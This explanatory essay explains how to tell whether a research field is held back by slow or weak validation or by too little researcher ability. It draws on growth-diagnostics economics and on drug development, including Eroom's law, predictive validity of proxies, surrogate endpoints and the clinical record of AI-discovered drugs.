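# How to tell whether a research field is limited by validation or by researcher ability

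## The two constraints and the signs that tell them apart

People usually explain slow progress in a research field in one of two ways. Either its researchers cannot find out quickly, cheaply or reliably which of their ideas are right, or too few of them come up with right ideas to begin with. Laboratories, trials, datasets and measuring devices address the first problem. A field with too few right ideas needs better scientists, because testing its current researchers' ideas in a new laboratory will mostly show that those ideas are wrong.

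Validation means finding out whether an idea is right, by experiment, proof, observation or use. The decisive test of an idea measures what the field ultimately cares about, such as whether patients live longer. Most day-to-day validation instead uses proxies, which are quicker, cheaper or safer measurements, such as whether a tumour shrinks. A proxy is useful to the extent that ideas that score well on it also do well on the decisive test, a property called predictive validity.

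Researcher ability is how well the people in a field, or its AI systems, produce, choose and develop ideas. It differs from research labour, which is the amount of research work available, whatever its quality. A university that hires fifty more average chemists increases its research labour but not its researcher ability.

The binding constraint on a field is the input whose increase would speed it up most, given the current supply of the others. Calling a field "limited by validation" therefore means that the next dollar would help most if spent on validation, whether or not the field has plenty of talent.

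AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than people. Anyone putting money or a career into alignment needs a view on what limits its progress. If the limit is researcher ability, the money is best spent on getting better researchers through recruitment, training, AI research agents or, as has been proposed, raising researchers' own intelligence. If the limit is validation, most of those researchers would be left waiting to test their ideas, so the money should go to better tests. The limit may well differ between the models people use today and the more capable ones that nobody can yet test.

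### A toy field

Suppose researchers in a field produce 200 ideas a year and can test 20 of them. One idea in 20 is right, and nobody can tell in advance which, so they test 20 at random and get one success a year on average. The number of successes a year is p × min(N, T), where N is the number of ideas produced that year, T is the number of tests the researchers can run, and p is the share of tested ideas that are right.

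| Change | Ideas (N) | Tests (T) | Share of tested ideas that are right (p) | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| Twice the ideas, same quality | 400 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| Twice the tests | 200 | 40 | 1 in 20 | 2 |
| Better choice of what to test | 200 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Ten times the tests | 200 | 200 | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| Twenty times the tests | 200 | 400 | 1 in 20 | 10 |

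Extra research labour at the same level of ability doubles the number of ideas, which achieves nothing here. Greater ability means choosing better which ideas to test, and here that helps exactly as much as doubling the number of tests. It could help much more, because ten of the 200 ideas are right, and a perfect chooser would find all ten with ten tests left over. Able people can therefore be worth a lot even in a field where tests are very scarce, because they waste fewer of them.

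But a researcher needs some basis for choosing, such as past verdicts, a theory that has survived earlier tests, or a proxy with decent predictive validity. All of these come from validation. Where verdicts arrive slowly or mislead, even very able people have little to learn from, and their chance of choosing correctly drifts back towards one in 20. In the harder cases, including alignment, people mainly disagree about how far ability can make up for missing tests.

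Doubling the tests and doubling the hit rate give the same result in the table, so we also need their costs to tell which constraint binds. If 20 extra tests cost $20 million and a hiring programme that doubles the hit rate costs $5 million, it is better to spend on ability, even though 180 ideas a year go untested.

The toy model also assumes that tests never err. Suppose instead that a test passes every right idea and one wrong idea in ten. Of the 20 ideas tested, one right idea passes and so do about two of the 19 wrong ones. The field reports about three successes a year, and nobody knows which one is real. Doubling the number of tests gives about six reported successes, about four of them false. Feedback latency therefore has to be measured as the time from having an idea to getting a verdict that people can trust, and a fast test that settles nothing doesn't shorten it.

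### How economists look for a binding constraint

Development economists have worked on a similar problem for two decades. A poor country typically lacks schooling, savings, roads, honest courts and much else, and its government cannot fix them all at once. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed looking for the one or two shortages that hold growth back now. In their model, slightly reducing one distortion has a direct effect on welfare, λ, plus indirect effects through every other distorted market. Because hardly anyone can predict the indirect effects, they advise reformers to target the distortion with the largest λ, where the direct gain is least likely to be cancelled out. They call this the "biggest bang for the reform buck".

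The worst-looking problem does not always have the largest λ. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily and still gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax, because its firms have nothing they want to invest in. Likewise, a field with dreadful equipment may be held back by something else.

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) then turned the approach into working methods. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022), a review of such methods, lists the four tests that came out of this work. A constraint probably binds if the scarce input has a high price, if growth responds strongly when the supply changes, if people are trying to get round the shortage, and if those who need the input least do best. All four tests apply to research, though some fit better than others.

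The price in question is a shadow price, meaning what people would give up for one more unit, whether or not anyone sells it. Around 2000, Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings and some of the lowest schooling in Latin America, so a checklist would have given them the same diagnosis. But Hausmann and colleagues found that Brazil had the highest real lending rate of the 16 Latin American countries they compared, and El Salvador the lowest. Returns to education were about the highest in the region in Brazil and below average in El Salvador. Brazil was therefore held back by a shortage of savings and perhaps of schooling, while firms in El Salvador lacked profitable uses for more of either. In research, the shadow price of validation shows up in the cost of a trial or the wait for telescope time, and that of ability in what laboratories will pay to hire one particular person. The useful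 comparison is between what a good laboratory would give up for one more decisive test and what it would give up for one more first-rate colleague.

Prices need to be read together with quantities. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Guidelines for Conducting a Constraints Analysis* (2009), written for countries seeking money from that US aid agency, give the example of cheap loans with little lending. Perhaps nobody wants to borrow, or banks have shut some borrowers out. Similarly, a laboratory may be idle because nobody has an idea worth testing, or because the people with ideas cannot get in. The guidelines also treat unemployment among recent graduates as a sign that their education is poor or irrelevant, since employers facing a real shortage of skills would have hired them. A field with many unemployed PhDs therefore has enough research labour, but may or may not have enough ability.

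The strongest evidence comes from seeing what happens when the supply of an input changes. El Salvador received a surge of money from emigrants, which should have set off an investment boom if a lack of savings was limiting investment. Instead, domestic saving fell by almost as much as the money coming in, and investment hardly moved. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, ask whether schooling limits growth, on which the evidence across countries is mixed. They show that schooling in Ghana came close to Mexico's level by 2005 while income per head stagnated, and that Thailand grew rich with less progress in schooling. These two cases prove little, since many other things were changing in both countries. Years of schooling can also be a poor measure of skill. In six of ten developing countries, half or more of the young adults who had finished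 primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. Schooling had increased there without improving skill, which is a good reason to be wary of measuring a field's ability by counting its doctorates.

Evidence of what limits a research field comes from episodes in which the field suddenly gains or loses one input while the others stay roughly constant. It might gain a new instrument (any tool, including software and datasets, that lets it measure or test what it could not before), lose its leading scientists to expulsion, or see the price of research labour collapse. Such episodes are rare and never isolate one input perfectly, but they deserve more weight than researchers' complaints, however numerous, because researchers reliably report being short of everything.

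How people work around a shortage is also a sign of what they lack, and it is fairly easy to observe and hard to fake. Brazilians borrowed abroad to make up for low savings at home, until the country's debt stood at 460 percent of its exports. Scientists who cannot run the decisive test build simulations, breed model animals, look for natural experiments and argue at length about proxies. Those in a field short of ability instead poach researchers, import methods from stronger fields, or turn the step that takes cleverness into a routine that ordinary people or software can follow.

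The last of the four tests looks at which kinds of work prosper. Deserts have camels and no hippos, so one can infer that water is scarce without measuring it. Rodrik (2010) applies this reasoning to economies in *Diagnostics before Prescription*: where capital is scarce, the industries that need the most of it grow slowest. Similarly, a field short of validation should have a lot of work that needs little of it, such as pure theory, simulation, commentary and studies of short-lived organisms. In a field short of ability, large and well-specified projects like cataloguing and screening should do well while conceptual problems remain untouched. This test transfers least well of the four, because funders and fashions also affect which work prospers.

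Critics doubt that the method works as intended, even in the field it was designed for. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, a newspaper column about its use by development banks, complains that it seldom yields priorities, because almost any issue can look like a major constraint in some context. Rodrik concedes that the evidence will rarely settle which constraint matters most, and claims only that the method narrows the list of candidates. Lippolis reports an objection from the economists Aghion and Durlauf that the method cannot handle a factor for which supply and demand are both lacking. The toy field has a similar problem. With 20 ideas and 20 tests, doubling either one alone adds nothing, but doubling both doubles the output. Someone who tried each remedy separately would therefore conclude that neither helps.

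### The signs in a research field

The table below applies this reasoning to six things an outsider can observe. A star researcher is one of the few people who account for a large share of a field's most valued results.

| Sign | If validation binds | If researcher ability binds | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback latency | Trusted verdicts take years | Trusted verdicts take days or weeks, and good ideas are still rare | The delay may come from an approval committee and have nothing to do with the test |
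| Cost per decisive test | One test eats a large part of a laboratory's budget | Tests cost little next to salaries | A cheap proxy can pass for a cheap decisive test |
| Response to new instruments | Results jump within a few years, in ordinary groups as well as famous ones | Little changes, or only a few groups find a use for the instrument | New instruments attract new money and new people at the same time |
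| Returns to star researchers | Results follow the equipment, and stars without it do little better than others | Results follow the people, and the field sags when they leave | Stars often get the scarce equipment first |
| Backlog of untested ideas | Ideas that experts rate highly wait for a test | Test capacity stands idle or goes to ideas nobody rates | Bad ideas are cheap, so a long queue may hold nothing of value |
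| Lasting disagreement among experts | Able people who know the same evidence disagree for decades | Experts soon agree whether a proposed answer works, and lack answers | One school may control hiring, which produces agreement without any test |

Of these signs, a field's response to new instruments deserves the most weight. It comes closest to the definition of a binding constraint, because it shows what happened when validation became easier. The backlog is probably the weakest sign, since almost every field has one and its importance depends on how good the waiting ideas are, which nobody has tested. In the toy field, 180 ideas go untested each year, and about nine of them are right.

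High returns to star researchers are also an ambiguous sign. They fit a field limited by ability, but they also fit a field with very few tests, where a handful of people are unusually good at choosing what to test. One can try to separate the two by asking what the stars do better than others. If they produce ideas that nobody else would have had, the field is short of ideas. If they mainly pick winners from a list that everybody shares, tests are scarce and the stars need fewer of them to find a good idea.

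Simply counting the rows in each column is also a mistake, because some signs overlap. As Lippolis explains, the four economic tests rest on Bayesian reasoning: an analyst starts with a prior probability that a constraint binds, then updates it according to how often countries with that constraint show the symptom. Suppose the odds start even, and long feedback latency is three times as common in fields limited by validation as in fields limited by ability. Seeing it moves the odds to three to one in favor of validation. If expensive decisive tests are also three times as common there, the two signs together would give nine to one if they were independent. But slow tests are often expensive because staff must be paid for as long as they run. In that case the second sign adds almost nothing, and the odds stay near three to one. For research fields, numbers like these are guesses, but double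 counting is still an error. A conflicting sign from a different source, such as a star researcher who keeps succeeding without equipment, is therefore more informative than another measure of how slow the tests are.

### Money, institutions and data

All six signs rest on the assumption that either validation or ability limits the field, but often neither does. A lack of money, a bad institution or a locked dataset can leave ideas untested, which looks like a validation problem, and drive able people away, which looks like an ability problem. An analyst has to rule these causes out first, because funding or a change in the rules may clear the backlog and bring people back without any advance in testing or talent. The Millennium Challenge Corporation warns its own analysts against stopping at a symptom such as "inadequate access to finance", which may be caused by a lack of competition among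 banks or by low saving. "Not enough experiments" is also a symptom that can have several causes.

Money is the easiest of these to check, at least in thought, by imagining where the extra money would go if a field's budget doubled. If researchers would buy twice as many good tests and hire twice as many good colleagues at today's prices, money was the constraint. If they would bid against each other for the same few trial sites or hours on a machine, the constraint was validation. If they would bid up the salaries of the same thirty people, it was ability. Hausmann and colleagues make a similar argument about Brazil. A better business climate there would have made more projects attractive without producing any savings to pay for them, so it would mainly have raised interest rates. Likewise, more ideas in a field that is short of tests would lengthen the queue for testing and add to the work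 of reviewing it.

Comparisons can help show whether institutions or access to data are holding a field back. If the same kind of experiment takes three months to start in one country and two years in another, the extra delay comes from institutions rather than the science. If people inside a company that holds the data advance much faster than equally able people outside it, access explains much of the difference. Neither comparison is decisive, since the company may also have hired better people, but both take little effort, and an analyst can make them before debating researchers' ability.

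### Constraints that move

A diagnosis also goes out of date, usually because the field has succeeded in easing the constraint. In the toy field, testing limits progress until the field runs 200 tests a year. Beyond that point, every idea gets tested, so further tests add nothing and the field is short of ideas instead. Someone who rightly called for more laboratories at 20 tests a year would be wrong to make the same argument at 200.

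The Dominican Republic went through this on a national scale. After a currency crisis, its government made modest reforms, and the country grew fast for about a decade on tourism, export assembly plants and money sent home by emigrants. Weak national institutions did not hold back the resorts or the plants much, because the resorts were enclosed and could manage with private security, and the plants had their own special rules. But the banks grew too, and the regulator was too weak to restrain them. When foreign tourism stopped abruptly after September 11, 2001, a Ponzi scheme in the banking system came to light, and the rescue added more than 20 percent of GDP to the public debt. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that growth had made good institutions more valuable until their absence became the constraint, not that the early reforms had aimed at the wrong thing.

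Rodrik therefore describes successful countries as those that keep finding the current constraint, removing it and looking for the next one. In research, the next constraint is sometimes visible in advance. For example, if AI makes research labour very cheap, ideas and code will accumulate faster than existing tests can check them, and a field that had enough tests last year may not have enough this year.

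## Drug development: weak proxies and slow answers

For decades drug companies have had more ideas than they could test, and their tools for producing and screening ideas have improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and the cost of screening a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted R&D cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, and drugs in clinical trials began to fail more often than they had in the 1970s.

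Scannell named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Eroom's law, the number of new drugs that US regulators approve per billion dollars of R&D halves about every nine years. That amounts to six or seven halvings between 1950 and 2010, which produce the 100-fold rise in cost.

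If the industry had mainly lacked molecules to try, all this should have made it more productive. Scannell and Bosley suspect that its proxies got worse at picking out molecules that help patients. In their model, a surprisingly small decline in the proxies would be enough to explain why productivity didn't rise.

### Searching for a rare good drug

In the model, drug discovery is a search through a large pool of candidates, which might be molecules or the proteins a drug could act on. A few of them (A) would win approval if a company developed them with unlimited skill and money. The rest (U) would not. Nobody can run trials on the whole pool, so researchers score each candidate on a proxy, such as how tightly it binds to a protein or whether it shrinks tumours in mice. They advance the candidates that score above a decision threshold and drop the others. The decisive result also has a threshold,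 because the regulator approves a drug only if it works well enough in patients.

A proxy test can go wrong by passing bad candidates or by rejecting good ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that pass, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad ones that pass. After one test, the ratio of good to bad candidates is

(A / U) × (TPR / FPR)

and every further test multiplies the ratio again by its own TPR / FPR.

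Suppose a pool holds one good drug candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, and a test passes half of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. That leaves one good candidate for every 100 bad ones, and a second test of the same quality leaves one for every ten. If both tests pass 10 percent of the bad candidates instead, they leave one good candidate for every 40 bad ones. Doubling the share of bad candidates that each test passes therefore means the company pays for four times as many failed trials per good drug.

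Scannell and Bosley link these rates to predictive validity, which they define as the correlation, ρ, between candidates' proxy scores and their decisive results. In the main version of the model, both the scores and the results follow bell curves. At ρ = 1 the proxy ranks candidates exactly as the decisive test would, and at ρ = 0 its ranking is no better than chance. Throughput determines how strict the decision threshold can be. A company that wants one molecule and can screen 100 has to accept the top 1 percent, whereas one that can screen 1,000 can accept only the top 0.1 percent. Cheaper screening therefore lets a company be more selective, which is useful only if the proxy scores predict the decisive results.

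Across much of the range studied, raising ρ by 0.1 increased the share of selected candidates that are truly good more than screening ten times as many candidates did. In some conditions, a change of 0.1 can offset a 100-fold change in throughput. When ρ is very low, increasing throughput by any amount achieves almost nothing. These results hold where good candidates are rare, as in early research, but less so in late trials, where many of the surviving drugs may work.

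Adding more tests doesn't make up for poor ones either. In one of their simulations, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a ρ of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for every good one it finds. Three tests in a row with a ρ of 0.6 need 70, and a larger share of the candidates they pass are bad. A second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first and poorly with results in patients.

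Most researchers would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in the correlation between a proxy and outcomes in patients (ρ), and few could detect it. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues point out in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that it would take hundreds of drugs to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. They estimate that this difference, across all the work that precedes human trials, could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters them. Companies rarely know ρ for the proxies they use, because candidates that fail a proxy never reach patients, so nobody learns how many would have worked. Chemists do find out whether their assay predicted the result in mice, but mice are also a proxy, and two proxies can agree while both are wrong about patients.

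### Picking the best of N candidates

A simplified calculation, which is an illustration and not part of Scannell and Bosley's paper, makes the result less mysterious. Measure proxy scores and true quality in standard deviations from the average candidate. With a correlation of ρ, a candidate that scores y on the proxy has an expected true quality of ρ × y. If a company screens N candidates and picks the top scorer, then

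expected true quality = ρ × E[max of N standard normals]

where the second factor is the average highest score among N random draws from a bell curve. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws, 3.24 for 1,000, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million.

| Candidates screened (N) | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
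| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

With ρ at 0.4, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected quality of the winner from 1.00 to 1.54. Keeping the 100 candidates and raising ρ to 0.6 increases it almost as much, to 1.50. The highest score rises more and more slowly as the list grows, because extreme values are rare, while ρ multiplies the highest score. The table also shows how slightly worse proxies could have cancelled decades of progress in screening, since a company that screens a million molecules at ρ = 0.4 does about as well as one that screens 10,000 at ρ = 0.5.

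The value of a better proxy also depends on how strict the test is. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, consider a trial that 39 percent of candidates pass. Raising its predictive validity from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a drug that passes the trial 18 percent more likely to succeed commercially. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 1.5 percent, because a test that passes 39 percent of candidates is too lenient to benefit much from extra accuracy. The pass rate is 39 percent in every case, so a company that tracks only how many of its drugs pass each stage can't tell whether its tests are good.

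### Where researcher ability comes in

The table suggests that supplying more drug candidates is the least valuable thing able researchers could do, and ordinary researchers can do it too.

If the average candidate improves by half a standard deviation, so does the expected winner. With 100 candidates and ρ at 0.4, its quality rises from 1.0 to 1.5, almost the same gain as from screening 100 times as many molecules. As in the toy field, ability can help a lot even where validation is poor, though chemists learn what a better candidate looks like mostly from drugs already tried in patients.

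Researchers can also judge untested candidates. Scannell and colleagues count an experienced scientist's gut feeling, or a committee's decision to proceed, as a decision tool that has a predictive validity (ρ), just as an assay does. Suppose an assay has a ρ of 0.4 and a chemist's hunches have a ρ of 0.3. If the hunches are unrelated to the assay scores, the best combination of the two has a ρ of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, which helps about as much as screening ten times as many candidates. If the chemist instead formed those hunches by watching the same assay for years, so that they correlate at 0.75 with its scores, the best combination has a ρ of 0.4, and the hunches add nothing. Good judgement helps when it draws on something the assay misses, such as experience with patients.

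The researchers who searched for stomach-acid drugs in the early 1970s were highly able. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth about a colleague, Brian Warrington, who worked on the search with the pharmacologist James Black. The group tested compounds in live animals, where they could measure acid production, side effects and the drug's passage through the body at the same time. Each round was slow and costly and covered very few compounds, but the chemists learned a lot from it. At least part of the group's ability lay in choosing what to measure, and that kind of ability is hard to separate from the quality of a field's validation.

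Scannell's impression is that today's drug industry has plenty of this knowledge but wastes it. He says that people in drug companies who work with disease models generally knew far more about them than he did, but they rarely call a model rubbish because they fear managers will cut their programme. This makes an institutional problem look like a shortage of judgement. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 dossiers that companies prepare for doctors before a first human trial. Fewer than a third included any justification for the choice of animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives.

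### Faster instruments and better instruments

The most telling sign of whether validation or researcher ability limits a field is how the field responds to new instruments, but this sign is easy to misread in drug development. Sequencers, screening robots and chemical libraries arrived one after another, and output per dollar kept falling. These instruments made the proxies cheaper but left the decisive test as slow and expensive as before, so the falling output doesn't show that the industry was short of good ideas. The response to a new instrument is informative only if the instrument's results predict what happens in patients better than earlier tests did, or predict it equally well but sooner.

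In the search for antibacterial drugs, researchers around 1930 tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals, while companies in the late 1990s and early 2000s screened about ten million against isolated bacterial proteins. Scannell and colleagues judge the older screens to have been more productive, even though throughput had since risen by a factor of tens of thousands. The comparison is imperfect because the early researchers were working in a new field, but nothing in the later record suggests that screening more compounds made up for not testing them in animals.

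In hepatitis C, by contrast, results jumped after a new tool arrived, as one would expect in a field limited by validation. It wasn't practical to develop drugs that attack the virus directly until researchers invented replicons, pieces of viral RNA that copy themselves reliably in cell cultures. With replicons, chemists could see whether a compound blocked this copying, and they went on to produce effective treatments.

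Human genetics has had a similar but milder effect. If people with a particular gene variant get a disease more or less often, comparing them with people who lack it serves as a rough natural trial of a drug that acts on that gene. Projects with this support are roughly twice as likely to succeed as those without it. The evidence is strongest for single-gene conditions that closely resemble the target disease, and much weaker for the small statistical associations found in large genome surveys.

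Cancer research shows how long a poor proxy can last. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. The cells in both screens multiply quickly. Some blood cancers also double in mass every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Drugs that poison dividing cells do little to a tumour in which few cells are dividing. According to Scannell and colleagues, the screens found drugs that worked in childhood leukaemias and other rare, fast-growing cancers, as one would expect. Doctors had known since the 1960s that a tumour's growth rate predicts its response to these drugs, but that knowledge took decades to change the tests.

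### Why costs kept rising

Scannell and Bosley explain Eroom's law by arguing that good disease models fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Models of stomach acid led to safe, effective drugs, which became cheap generics, and companies then had little reason to look for more. Cancer cell lines did not lead to enough good drugs, so the diseases remained and researchers kept using the cell lines. The models in use therefore get worse on average over time, even if no single model does. Scannell and Bosley add that companies made this worse by adopting fast, cheap molecular tests with low predictive validity, because managers can't count validity the way they count molecules.

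This fits the case histories well, but it remains a hypothesis. Nobody has measured the average predictive validity of the industry's models in 1950 and 2010, and for the reasons above it would be hard to do. The best outside support comes from an analysis, cited by Scannell and colleagues, of about 15,000 pairings of a drug mechanism with a disease. Success rates were very high for proton pump inhibitors, a class of stomach-acid drugs, and very low in cancer, but this could also be because stomach conditions are easier to treat than tumours.

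Several other things could have raised costs, and Scannell himself had listed four in 2012:

- New drugs must beat an ever-growing stock of good, cheap old ones. He calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem.
- Regulators have tolerated less and less risk since the thalidomide disaster, in line with what the public wants.
- Companies that were earning high returns got used to solving problems with money and staff.
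- They overestimated what molecular biology and mass screening could do.

He told Lubroth that he still thinks the list is broadly correct for 1950 to 2010. Tighter regulation makes the decisive test more expensive, and better existing drugs raise the standard a new one has to meet. Neither explanation requires researchers to have become less able, and neither does the last item on the list, which is mostly an earlier version of the predictive validity argument.

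The most popular rival explanation is that earlier researchers picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley object that its supporters seldom say what the fruit is and tend to judge how high it hangs from the fall in productivity, which makes the argument circular. They also think its supporters underrate how hard the old discoveries were. These are fair criticisms of how people use the metaphor, but the remaining diseases could still be harder. Scannell and Bosley's own account is a version of the same explanation, in which the low-hanging fruit is diseases with good models.

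The number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped declining in about 2010 and has stayed roughly flat since, according to Scannell. Scannell and colleagues link the recovery in approvals to genetics, a shift towards rare diseases that researchers can model faithfully, and managers' greater willingness to stop failing projects. The first two improve validation, while the third makes better use of evidence that companies already had.

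Better models remain scarce partly because companies earn little from developing them. Cancer researchers told Scannell that they knew their models were poor. But if a company paid for a better model and used it to find a promising protein, competitors could read the early trial results and pursue the same protein without having paid for the model. Knowledge of how to test a new molecule is much harder to protect than the molecule itself, which can be patented. Universities don't fill the gap because checking whether a mouse resembles a patient is tedious and seldom advances a researcher's career.

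### Eighteen years for an answer

Companies rely on proxies largely because the decisive test is slow, and slowness also affects which problems they take on. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) opens with two trials of prostate cancer treatments that both appeared in 2011. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. It found that the treatment added 3.9 months of life. The other enrolled men with localised cancer, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. It also found that treatment improved survival, but it took longer because healthier patients live longer and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to die. A private company paid for the short trial and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

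Budish and colleagues then counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Some trials enrolled patients at several stages, so the groups overlap.

| Patients | Share alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has come back | Very low | More than 17,000 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant organs) | About 10 percent | Nearly 12,000 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | About 50 percent | About 10,000 |
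| Localised | About 70 percent | Just over 6,000 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

A ten-percentage-point rise in five-year survival goes with about 9 percent fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life at stake hardly changes this. On its own, the pattern could just mean that early cancers are scientifically harder, or that dying patients want new drugs more urgently.

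Blood cancers provide a check because regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints for them, which are proxies a trial may use in place of survival. In leukaemia, doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether the disease has gone into remission, without waiting years for deaths. Of the blood cancer drugs that Budish and colleagues could check, 92 percent won approval on a surrogate, compared with 53 percent for other cancers. Among blood cancers, the number of trials doesn't fall as survival rises.

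Blood cancers have more trials than other cancers only where a surrogate shortens the wait for results. Among the deadliest cancers, where patients die so soon that a surrogate saves little time, the two groups have about the same number. If blood cancers attracted more research for an unrelated reason, such as simpler biology, they should have more trials at every level of survival. The data include only a few blood cancers, but this is good evidence that the wait itself reduces research.

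The patent system is partly to blame. Companies usually file a patent when they discover a drug, and the patent lasts 20 years, so an 18-year trial leaves almost no time to profit from it. The roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and named their funder all had public money. But publicly funded trials also become rarer as survival rises, by 8.6 percent for every ten points, and privately funded ones by a further 4.4 percent. Public funders don't depend on patents, so patents can't explain why they also prefer quick answers. However, public trials often study drugs that companies have already developed, so companies' preferences may partly determine what public trials can test.

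Slow answers may also drive able researchers away from cancer prevention, which would then look short of talent.

Budish and colleagues estimated the loss by asking how patients with other cancers would have fared if their survival rates had improved between 1973 and 2003 as those of blood cancers did. Five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about one extra year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that is around 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. They call the estimate "rough at best".

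The history of the cancer screens gives another reason for caution. Blood cancers grow fast, like the cells researchers used in the laboratory, so the laboratory tests may also have predicted results better for these cancers. Some of the extra survival could then come from better early proxies rather than shorter trials. Both are forms of better validation, but the 890,000 years would overstate what shorter trials alone could achieve.

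### When a surrogate can stand in for survival

A surrogate helps only if treatments that improve it also lengthen lives. A marker may predict very well which patients will live longer but not which drugs will help them, because it can correlate with survival without affecting it. Predictive validity addresses this when it is measured across candidate treatments, as the correlation between their effects on the surrogate and their effects on survival. The same question applies to the benchmarks that alignment researchers use as proxies, since methods that improve the scores may not improve alignment.

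The evidence for surrogates varies widely by disease. It is fairly strong for blood cancers, where doctors broadly agree that remission tracks survival. Survival also improved as the number of trials grew, which would not have happened if relying on remission had led companies to develop useless drugs. In prostate cancer, doctors can measure a blood protein called PSA, but when Budish and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether a treatment that lowers PSA makes men live longer. A company could run fast, cheap trials on PSA and end up with drugs that lower it without extending life.

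Heart disease probably has the most successful surrogates. The Framingham Heart Study, a US government project that followed people for decades, identified high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol as major risk factors. Later trials helped confirm that lowering them prevents illness, and regulators then accepted both as surrogates. Most of the major heart drugs, including statins and beta-blockers, reached the market on that basis. The age-adjusted death rate from heart disease in the United States has halved since 1968, though lifestyle changes account for part of the decline.

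Framingham also shows that somebody has to run the slow test, often for decades, before anyone can rely on a surrogate, and every company in the field then benefits. To get drugs for serious diseases to patients sooner, US regulators have been able since 1992 to approve a drug on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided the company carries out a further study afterwards to test whether the drug provides that benefit.

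By the time of Budish and colleagues' paper, US regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. Cervical cancer vaccines, for example, won approval because they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease. A trial can detect that infection years before any tumour appears.

### AI-designed drugs and the wait for late trials

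AI now lets a company propose and refine candidate drugs far more cheaply, while trials in patients work much as they did before. This is close to an ideal experiment, in which one would increase the supply and perhaps the quality of ideas, leave validation unchanged, and see whether more medicines result.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis of early results from companies built around AI, found that 80 to 90 percent of their molecules succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's historical average. Phase 1 mainly checks safety and dose in a small group of people. In phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, roughly the usual rate.

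Differences in predictive validity can explain the split. Chemists have decent proxies for whether a molecule will dissolve, reach the bloodstream and avoid obvious toxicity, so a system that optimises those proxies produces molecules that do well in phase 1. The proxies are weakest for predicting whether blocking a given protein will relieve a disease, and AI had no visible advantage there. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, similarly distinguishes finding a ligand, a molecule that binds to a target, from finding a drug, which must satisfy many more conditions.

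Better phase 1 results are useful, but improving phase 2 results could add many more successful drugs. The FDA's rule of thumb, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, is that about 70 percent of drugs get through phase 1, 33 percent through phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent through phase 3. If the other rates and the number of entrants stayed the same, raising the phase 1 rate to 85 percent would produce about a fifth more successful drugs, while doubling the phase 2 rate would produce twice as many.

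By late 2026 clinical results had not shown a rise in late-stage success. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", and that AI-derived drugs run into the same phase 2 bottleneck as other drugs. One of the paper's writers, echoing the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers, says in the biotech newsletter Timmerman Report that AI is everywhere in the industry except in its productivity statistics. Fortune (2025) reported that a drug from the AI company Recursion proved safe in a mid-stage trial but gave little evidence that it worked. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' AI-identified candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

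Too few AI drugs have completed phase 2 to show whether AI raises the success rate. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, cites an analysis in which only eight had done so, or 6.8 percent of those it covered. If the true success rate were the ordinary 33 percent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least four of eight drugs succeeded. A sample this small could just as easily fail to show a real improvement. Most drugs designed with the much stronger AI systems of 2026 cannot have reached phase 2 yet because of feedback latency.

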